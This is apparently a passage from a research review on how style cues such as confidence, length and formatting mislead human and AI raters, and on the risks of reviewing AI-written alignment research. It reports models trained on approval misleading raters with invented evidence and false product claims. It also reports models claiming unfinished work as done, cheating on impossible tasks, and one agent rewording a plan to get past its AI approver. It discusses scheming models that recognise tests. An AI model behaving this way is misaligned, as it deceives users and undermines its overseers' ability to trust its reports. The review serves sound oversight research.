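In the example, polish and quality are unrelated. They could also be negatively correlated, for instance if a short reply has room for reassurance or caveats but not both. With the largest bonus and a correlation of −0.6, the winning answer's expected quality is −0.22, so the developer would do better to pick an answer at random.

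### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters overlook more errors in some styles than in others. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

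| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about 11 times as many errors in those answers as the crowdworkers did. This is what the confidence heuristic predicts, and it happened despite instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' figures are rough because they cover only about 60 outputs per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing.

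Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way; if anything, the crowdworkers missed more of them in the simple answers. It did seem to hide repetition, which the researchers found in 15.2 percent of the complex answers and the crowdworkers found in only 3.2 percent.

A different group of people gave the answers an overall score, which is closer to what approval training uses. More assertive answers got higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may just sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusing to answer did. A model trained on such scores would learn to guess confidently rather than decline to answer.

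Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that an answer can be good without sounding so assertive.

### Length and formatting

The bias toward longer answers can be small in preference data and become large after training. In one dataset examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers that raters chose averaged 956 characters and the ones they rejected averaged 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers.

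*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows that a small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to favor formatting. The researchers started with 71,600 pairs of answers and added some pairs in which the two answers were identical except for formatting, always labeling the formatted one as better. Pairs with bold type made up 0.7 percent of the training data and pairs with lists 1.4 percent. A standard reward model trained on this data favored bold answers 89.0 percent of the time and answers with lists 92.5 percent of the time. The model could fit the added pairs only by giving formatted answers higher scores. Real raters, however, are less consistent than these artificial labels.

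Real raters do seem susceptible to such cues. The French government runs a website where people compare two models' answers, and its report, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting.

Reward models can also have stronger biases than the people they imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language models acting as judges preferred structured answers 89.5 percent of the time and wordy ones 60.1 percent of the time. On vagueness and jargon, their preferences differed from people's more than half the time. The study traced these biases to training data in which the answers people chose contained some of these features more often than the answers they rejected.

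People don't always prefer the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test made entirely of votes from Arena, a public site for comparing models. In every vote, the losing answer was at least 30 percent longer than the winning one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that just gives longer answers higher scores will fail this test.

Developers have known about length bias for years, and newer reward models can overcorrect for it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to grade-school math questions and found that an older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while state-of-the-art models could give them lower scores. Overcorrection is also a mistake, because some questions need a long answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of reducing length bias made reward models worse overall at predicting people's choices, and more than doubled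 their failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that fixing one bias can lead a model to exploit others during training. If longer answers no longer earn higher scores, the model can still raise its score with headings, flattery or an assertive tone. Developers who fix the length bias therefore can't conclude that style has stopped affecting the scores.

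### Raters misled after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. Programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. For the reading task, the researchers tried both a general reward model, trained on votes from the public site, and one trained on judgments of similar answers.

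| Task | Gain in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. Raters didn't put in less effort. The programmers spent slightly longer judging programs the model wrote after training than those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes.

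On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but raters found it more convincing after training. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. But the programs it wrote became less polished. They had fewer clearly separated parts and more tangled logic, so raters couldn't follow the code and relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. Training on approval doesn't necessarily make a model's output more fluent, because raters can also miss mistakes when the output is hard to follow.

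*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the code and finds that the reading model had almost no chance to learn to be right. It could only guess an answer and then argue well for it. The software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to find the answer, according to GPT-4o, and the reward models scored answers without seeing the passage.

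Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. So the missing text probably explains why the original model couldn't improve, but not everything that went wrong.

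They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another reason the programs were tangled.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's group. They say cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended.

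Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so the original study's finding that those models misled raters still stands. The experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, but better evidence of what happens when a model is rewarded by a judge who can't see the facts. People who review research are sometimes in that position. Even the critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

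### Rating an answer before its consequences are known

Customers can tell whether a conversation with a shop assistant was pleasant before they can tell whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise customers on products whose features the customers couldn't see. Another language model played the customers and rated the advice. When it did so right after the conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose during training, but the customers' outcomes got worse.

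In a second version, the simulated customers gave a rating only after learning what they had bought. The researchers then had 200 people shop with an assistant trained on either immediate or delayed ratings. Right after the conversation, people rated the two about equally, with 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-rating assistant and 3.69 for the delayed-rating one. Once people knew whether the product met their needs, they rated the first assistant 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate was 64 percent with the first and 23 percent with the second.

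The same group examined the assistants' claims more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). When an assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9 percent of the time before training on immediate ratings and 84.5 percent afterward. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The researchers also estimated the assistant's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. These estimates suggested that the assistant had mainly stopped reporting the facts rather than lost track of them.

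The researchers created a strong incentive to give a pleasing answer by asking about the cheapest product, which a customer would be happiest to hear was suitable. The models were also small, and all the training feedback was simulated. The harm was mostly limited to shopping. On a general test of whether a model makes things up, the average score fell from 0.44 to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and rose to 0.50 after training on informed ones.

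Giving raters better information therefore removed most of the problem in this setting. The method needs an outcome that someone can observe or simulate well. It is much harder to simulate whether a research argument will hold up than whether a television has 8K resolution.

### Persuasion and accuracy

A model trained for approval learns to persuade only as a side effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what happens when persuasion is the goal. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

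Further training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. These methods worked by getting models to use more information, and where they made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A model that puts more claims into each reply may run out of accurate ones, so this doesn't show that people find false claims more convincing than true ones. Either way, the reader sees an argument that looks well supported and has no time to check most of it.

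The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only if it had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length.

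This suggests the advantage comes mostly from supplying a lot of information quickly. Changing one's mind after learning many relevant facts is reasonable, but the amount of information can also work as a cue, like the number of arguments in Chaiken's 1980 experiment.

### When approval and correctness agree

Human ratings contain plenty of useful information. In Hosking's data, six of ten kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score, and the other four were too rare to matter much. When raters can easily see what is wrong with an answer, training on their approval pushes a model toward better answers, as selection did in every row of the best-of-16 table.

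Another option is to reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models only for a right answer or a program that passed every test, correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than after training on the imperfect rewards. Developers now train models extensively on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check.

A check can miss errors too. In the main programming experiment, software rather than people rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose to imitate how raters check code. In one case, a program written after this training passed every test that a rater tried but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3 percent of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

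Rewarding only the final answer also does not improve the explanation. On the reading task, the model trained on correctness gave unconvincing explanations, and raters often said they were unsure whether its answers were right. Developers who want explanations that people find clear probably have to ask people to rate them, and those raters will respond to the same cues as before.

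## What could go wrong when researchers review AI-written safety work?

Reviewers could approve a safety report that reads well but reaches the wrong conclusion, and they might not discover the mistake until people are using the AI system. Nobody knows how likely this is. The concern is mostly theoretical, although researchers have seen language models write convincing false proofs and claim to have finished work that they hadn't. In one recent test, experts easily rejected weak AI-written research, but the papers were also badly written, so the test doesn't show whether experts would reject equally weak research that was written well.

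*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), examines a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI *agents*, which are language models that can carry out long tasks such as running experiments. Each generation of agents would help assess the safety of the next, and the developer would deploy the new agents if the assessment looked good enough.

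In this plan, a safety assessment is an estimate of the probability that a new model isn't *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either, but argue that these agents could still produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

### Judgments that are hard to check

Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as writing code that has to run. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning they have no such test, but people can still judge some of them reliably. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the criteria are hard to define. In a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake.

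Deciding what a safety test shows about a model in use is one such task. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous model real power to see whether it misuses that power, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much they can infer about deployment from the results.

Reviewers could also go wrong when they combine evidence from several papers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe, and that agents then write ten papers, each describing a test that the model passed. A safe model would pass every test, and a scheming one would have a 50 percent chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

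But the ten tests may all depend on one assumption about how models work. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass everything. Then

P(passes all ten | scheming) = 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 percent. Another thousand papers based on the same assumption would still leave it at about 9 percent. A reviewer could check every paper and find nothing wrong, because the mistake lies in treating them as independent. A long list of papers also looks like broad agreement, which is itself a cue that readers tend to trust.

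### Which errors would remain

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to find. The most important is that developers train models on human approval, which discourages the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

In another invented example, an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Suppose training removes exactly the errors they caught, leaving 10 obvious and 80 subtle ones. The agent now makes 90 errors instead of 200. But if reviewers are as good as before at spotting each kind, they now catch only about 28 percent of its errors, down from 55 percent. The number of errors they find falls from 110 to 25, which makes the agent's improvement look larger than it is.

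AI errors may also differ from human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested might see the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read, and future agents may rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

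In most fields, later work eventually exposes mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and this did little harm before an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. If a safety assessment is wrong, the first clear sign could be serious harm caused by the deployed model. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin similarly suggests that alignment research may lack tasks whose real outcomes provide safe feedback.

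Bowkis and colleagues didn't test these claims experimentally or estimate how often reviewers would miss such errors. Their point about approval has some support from Wen's experiments, in which raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Their point about unfamiliar errors rests on examples. However, some errors may be easier to find than in human research, because agents can leave complete code and logs of everything they did.

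### An invented safety report

Everything in this example is made up. An AI agent writes a 40-page report on a training method meant to stop a model from deceiving people. It put the model through 2,000 test scenarios in which lying would pay off, such as selling a car with a hidden fault. The model lied in 31 percent of them before the training and in 2 percent afterward, which the agent shows in a clean bar chart. It also presents a theorem. If n scenarios come independently from one source, then at least 95 percent of the time

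true rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

where the true rate is how often the model would lie across all the scenarios that this source could produce. For 2,000 scenarios the last term is 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate should be at most 4.7 percent. The summary reads:

> Our method eliminates most deceptive behavior. We prove that the trained model deceives users in fewer than 5 percent of deployed interactions.

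The figures are right, and the theorem is a standard result in statistics, but it applies only to scenarios from the same source as the test. The agent generated all 2,000 scenarios from one template, which it also used for training, and real conversations don't come from that template. The model may have become truthful, or it may have learned to recognize the template and tell the truth only in those scenarios. The test would give the same 2 percent even if the model still lied 31 percent of the time everywhere else.

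A reviewer with only an hour would see the 5 percent figure in the summary, the introduction and the conclusion, and seeing it repeated could make it seem truer. The word "prove" could make the reviewer less likely to check the claim, much as Sah's participants were less likely to buy feedback on a confident adviser. Forty pages also look thorough, and machine learning researchers gave higher scores to peer reviews that had been padded. The chart probably wouldn't sway the reviewer much, since redundant charts didn't persuade people in the replications.

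The theorem may mislead the reviewer most. It is an example of mathiness, and a reviewer who spends half the hour confirming it may feel that they have checked the whole argument. The mathematics doesn't show whether the test predicts what happens in use, and if a respected laboratory's name is on the report, it will probably influence the reviewer most on that question.

To find the flaw, the reviewer needs a check that would turn out differently if the model had only learned the template.

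| Check | If the model became truthful | If it only learned the template |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | 2% | 2% |
| Check the proof | Correct | Correct |
| Test more scenarios from the template | About 2% | About 2% |
| Test scenarios that other people wrote independently | Low | Up to about 31% |
| Compare scenarios the model takes for tests with ones it takes for real | Similar rates | More lying when it thinks the scenario is real |

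A careful reviewer could do everything in the first three rows and still approve the report. The quickest way to spot the problem is to send one email asking where the scenarios came from. Even good results in the last two rows wouldn't prove that the model is truthful in use, because a capable model might recognize the new scenarios as tests without revealing it. The agent could fairly have written, "The model lied in 2 percent of scenarios built from our template. We don't know how often it would lie in use."

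### False proofs and unfinished work

Mathematicians have already found deep flaws in AI-written arguments that seemed convincing. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five problems from their specialty, the study of how to choose the best set of items when each extra item tends to add less value. They expected a strong student to solve each problem within a day. GPT-5 got three nearly right, and on one of these it disproved their conjecture. Its proofs for the other two were wrong, although they "initially appeared plausible and even convincing."

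On one of the problems it failed, GPT-5 at first only restated known results. When Feldman and Karbasi asked for something more general with a full proof, it ran for nearly 12 minutes and returned an answer labeled a "complete, self-contained proof". The proof used a technique that doesn't work for the type of function in question. It also dropped a factor smaller than 1 from a lower bound, which makes the guarantee look better than it is. GPT-5 added a justification at one doubtful step, but the justification was for a different inequality.

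GPT-5 also wrote, correctly, that its formula matches known results in three special cases. Mathematicians often check a new formula this way, so a hurried reviewer might have found the match reassuring. But the formula can match in those cases even if the proof fails in all others.

These were only five problems and one model, and newer systems do better. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best of four systems got six or seven of ten research problems essentially right. To check the answers, the organizers paid experts and brought them together for two days. More reliable AI-written proofs can therefore still take a lot of expert time to check.

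Software can check proofs written in a formal language. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) accepts only proofs written in one such language, Lean, so persuasive prose can't earn a system any credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent on the paper's 68 open problems.

A more ordinary problem is that AIs oversell their work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left large, hard-to-check tasks unfinished but reported them as done. They tended to skip the trickier parts. Their summaries listed many completed steps, sometimes with checkmarks, and mentioned the gaps only in passing or not at all. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically answered right away that they hadn't.

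Asking that question takes little effort, which suggests that many of these errors are easy to catch once someone looks. Greenblatt bases his account mostly on his own experience, and he gives models unusually difficult work. He estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work.

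Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent. People can easily recognize a false claim of success on an impossible task, so these figures measure how often models will overstate their work but not how often reviewers would believe them.

### When experts weren't fooled

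In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing time for experiments. One question, from a team that included researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. One author from each original team then reviewed the agent's version as if for a conference.

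The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent in the invented safety report makes the same kind of mistake when it generalizes from one template to all deployed interactions.

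This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experts can avoid being misled by polished writing, because these papers had little polish. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the papers scored 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity even after the researchers had asked for a more readable version. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on the same questions, while a typical reviewer of a safety report would know less and have less time.

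The agents' behavior also differed from the overselling that Greenblatt describes. They tended to abandon exciting claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results in the final papers. When automated reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the research. These changes make a paper more accurate about its limits, but readers can miss the most important caveat in a long list.

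Kirgis's team saw similar failures when they tested a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the two questions. But two questions are a very small sample. The researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study.

### Failures that researchers can measure

AI agents do much better when safety work has a measurable goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built "automated alignment researchers" from Claude Opus 4.8. These agents invented training methods to reduce ten known problems in small models, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. A separate program scored each method on several tests whose questions the agents never saw.

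For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on another test that the agents hadn't trained for. The methods chosen for more testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost every problem in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. The invented report lacked checks like these. Its flaw is realistic, because when the agents worked toward a single test, their methods didn't carry over to others.

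Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. On all seven problems the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, since each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for a person to check by rerunning them. An automated monitor flagged 39 for cheating, mostly for resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the AI model that had to approve its plan. One agent planned to copy the style of a test and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. But if an agent will word a plan to get it past a reviewer,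 people can't trust its descriptions of its own work without checking them.

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that their tests are only a proxy for how a model behaves in deployment. So someone still has to judge what the scores mean, though how well an agent writes matters much less.

Much safety research may be easier to judge than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith writes that a lot of empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

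Human-written safety research has the same weaknesses. People also choose convenient tests, share assumptions and write to please reviewers, and the reviewers are inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers of AI-written work should therefore compare it with human research as it is actually done. This comparison matters most when agents produce much more work than people did, because even a lower error rate could mean more mistakes in total.

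### Would less polish help reviewers?

A search found no experiment in which safety researchers judged the same work in polished and unpolished versions. The closest study, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), had people edit abstracts written by AI or by humans. On average, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts, but participants with doctorates changed more in the AI-written ones. Polish may make less experienced people less critical, but the AI-written abstracts may also have needed less editing. The result may not apply to safety review, because editing an abstract is a different task from deciding whether a model is safe.

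An experiment could test this directly by varying the polish of safety reports while keeping their content fixed. Researchers could plant errors like the one in the invented report in half of the reports, then give safety researchers either a polished or a rough version of each. They would count both the errors the reviewers missed and the sound reports they wrongly rejected, since a reviewer who rejected every report would miss no errors.

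Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise: one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors reviewers miss. The organizers could also give some reviewers rougher versions of the same papers to learn whether polish is part of why reviewers miss errors.

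## Are AI reviewers swayed by the same cues?

AI reviewers respond to some of the same cues as people, especially a confident tone. An *AI reviewer* is a language model that reads a paper and writes a review, usually with a score. In the best experiment so far, AI reviewers scored confident versions of papers higher than very cautious ones, but whether the English sounded native barely affected the scores.

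An AI reviewer that ignored style would remedy many of the problems in human review. Someone impressed by a polished safety report could ask it for a second opinion. But if the AI is swayed by the same polish, its opinion will repeat the reader's mistake while looking like independent confirmation. Many people already rely on such opinions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector labeled 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as AI-generated.

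### Confident and cautious versions of one paper

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. They told it to leave every claim, number and citation unchanged. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version got the higher score, and how often it was the only one a reviewer scored high enough to accept.

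| AI reviewer | Confident scored higher | Cautious scored higher | Only confident accepted | Only cautious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Confident versions scored higher 1.3 to 7 times as often as cautious ones did, depending on the AI reviewer. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they accepted nearly everything.

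The average gap in scores was between 0.1 and 0.8 points. An AI reviewer's score varies when it reviews an identical paper twice, so some decisions would have changed by chance. Those changes should favor each version about equally often, but Claude accepted the confident version and not the cautious one more than seven times as often as the reverse.

All six reviewers also tended to give confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so the effect wasn't limited to how well they thought a paper was written.

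Macharla Vasu's team also made versions with wording typical of native or non-native English speakers. Four of the six reviewers rated the native-like versions as clearer, but no reviewer's overall scores differed significantly between the two.

The difference in wording might have been too subtle to matter, so the researchers told the reviewers to give writing style substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then favored the native-like version 6.8 times as often as it favored the other, and three more reviewers significantly preferred the native-like version. Evidently they could detect the difference but had mostly disregarded it before this instruction. Every version was grammatical, so the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers penalize mistakes in English.

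### A penalty for hedging

The reviewers seem to penalize caution more than they reward confidence. All six scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, while Claude and Gemini scored them below.

To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, the researchers used software to edit the rewritten papers and gave them to three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three, while removing the added boosters made a significant difference only for Claude. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered scores, which is odd if boosters impress AI reviewers. However, the software inserted words by fixed rules and may have produced clumsy sentences. Clumsiness could also explain part of the drop in scores from added hedges. It is less likely to explain the low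 scores of the cautious versions themselves, because a capable language model had rewritten those.

A more serious problem is that such heavy hedging may change what a paper claims. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The researchers illustrate the styles with a passage from their own introduction, which describes changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content." The cautious version has "while seeking to preserve" instead. A reviewer could reasonably give less credit to authors who say only that they tried to preserve the content.

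The researchers' checks don't settle this. The cautious versions scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, but two texts can score very high on such a measure when one has "shows" where the other has "may show". On a stricter measure of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the cautious versions' score only to 0.935, so other wording had probably changed as well.

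Still, both versions reported the same results, so a reviewer who judged the results directly should have given them similar marks for evidence. The experiment is good evidence that AI reviewers penalize very heavy hedging, but weaker evidence about how they respond to ordinary differences between authors. The confident versions were much closer to the originals in number of hedges, and most reviewers gave the two similar scores.

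### Complex abstracts

In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) looked for signs of bias by comparing ChatGPT's quality scores with expert scores for 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. In many fields, long, complex abstracts were more strongly associated with high scores from ChatGPT than with high scores from experts. In clinical medicine, for example, the correlation between sentence length and score was 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for experts.

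This fits a bias toward complex prose, but the comparison is uneven. ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts, and its scores were averaged over many attempts, which removes much of the random variation that weakens correlations. The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers used Thelwall's estimates for 3,000 articles, including those behind the figures for clinical medicine, and departmental averages for the full set. Thelwall's estimates are one person's judgments, and a department's average is a poor guide to any single article. Both problems would weaken the correlations for experts even if ChatGPT had no bias.

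### Papers written by AI

If AI reviewers like the style that language models write in, they may favor AI-written papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation with 100 human-written ICLR papers and 100 AI-written ones on matching topics. The AI reviewer accepted 78 percent of the AI-written papers and 49 percent of the human-written ones, even though the AI-written papers reported no real experiments. To save time, the researchers had a model predict the results.

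Li's team then showed people the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer most strongly preferred the AI-written paper. People clearly didn't share that strong preference. They judged the human-written paper better 56.7 percent of the time and the AI-written one 33.3 percent. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that people generally prefer the human-written papers, and these were the pairs where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong.

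DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers in the main simulation, but reviewer models from other companies showed the same pattern. The AI reviewer also gave lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts used more words about problems such as risk and bias. That tendency would be a problem in a reviewer of safety research, but it is only a correlation, and human reviewers had also given middling scores to the papers that the AI reviewer kept rejecting.

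*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined real conference reviews and found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak. This appears to explain why AI-assisted reviews seemed especially kind to AI-assisted papers, a pattern that disappeared after adjusting for paper quality.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted reviews add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 60 percent of AI-assisted papers and 30 percent of other papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.6 points on average and the others gain 0.3, even if the reviews don't favor AI-assisted papers as such. This leniency is still a problem because reviews are supposed to identify weak papers.

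### Where AI reviewers find fault

AI reviewers may notice flaws that human reviewers miss, because the AI reviewers read parts of a paper that people skip. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review papers with long appendices. On papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62 percent of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4 percent in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. The AI-reviewed papers had at least 15 pages of appendix and the human-reviewed papers at least 10, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

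The models often compared the main text with the appendix and pointed out mismatches, such as a term whose weight in an equation differed from its weight in the appendix. Such comparisons could help reviewers catch mathiness. They could also have helped with the invented safety report if an appendix had mentioned that all 2,000 scenarios came from one template.

But the models almost never criticized a paper's opening pages, where authors explain what the problem is and why it matters. People often challenge this framing. A reviewer who accepts it may check every detail of a test without asking whether it was the right test. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure whether the criticisms were correct, so we don't know how many of the extra criticisms were useful.

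Human reviews now also contain more criticism of this kind. Its share stayed between 6 and 11 percent in reviews written from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 11.3 percent in 2025 and 27.6 percent in 2026. Reviewers may be copying points from AI reviews, but the researchers acknowledge that the timing alone doesn't prove this.

### An experiment at a real conference

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested whether letting reviewers use language models changes their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies. One banned language models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

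The first comparison used 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy. The organizers randomly assigned 1,686 of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of these and 26.5 percent of the rest, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

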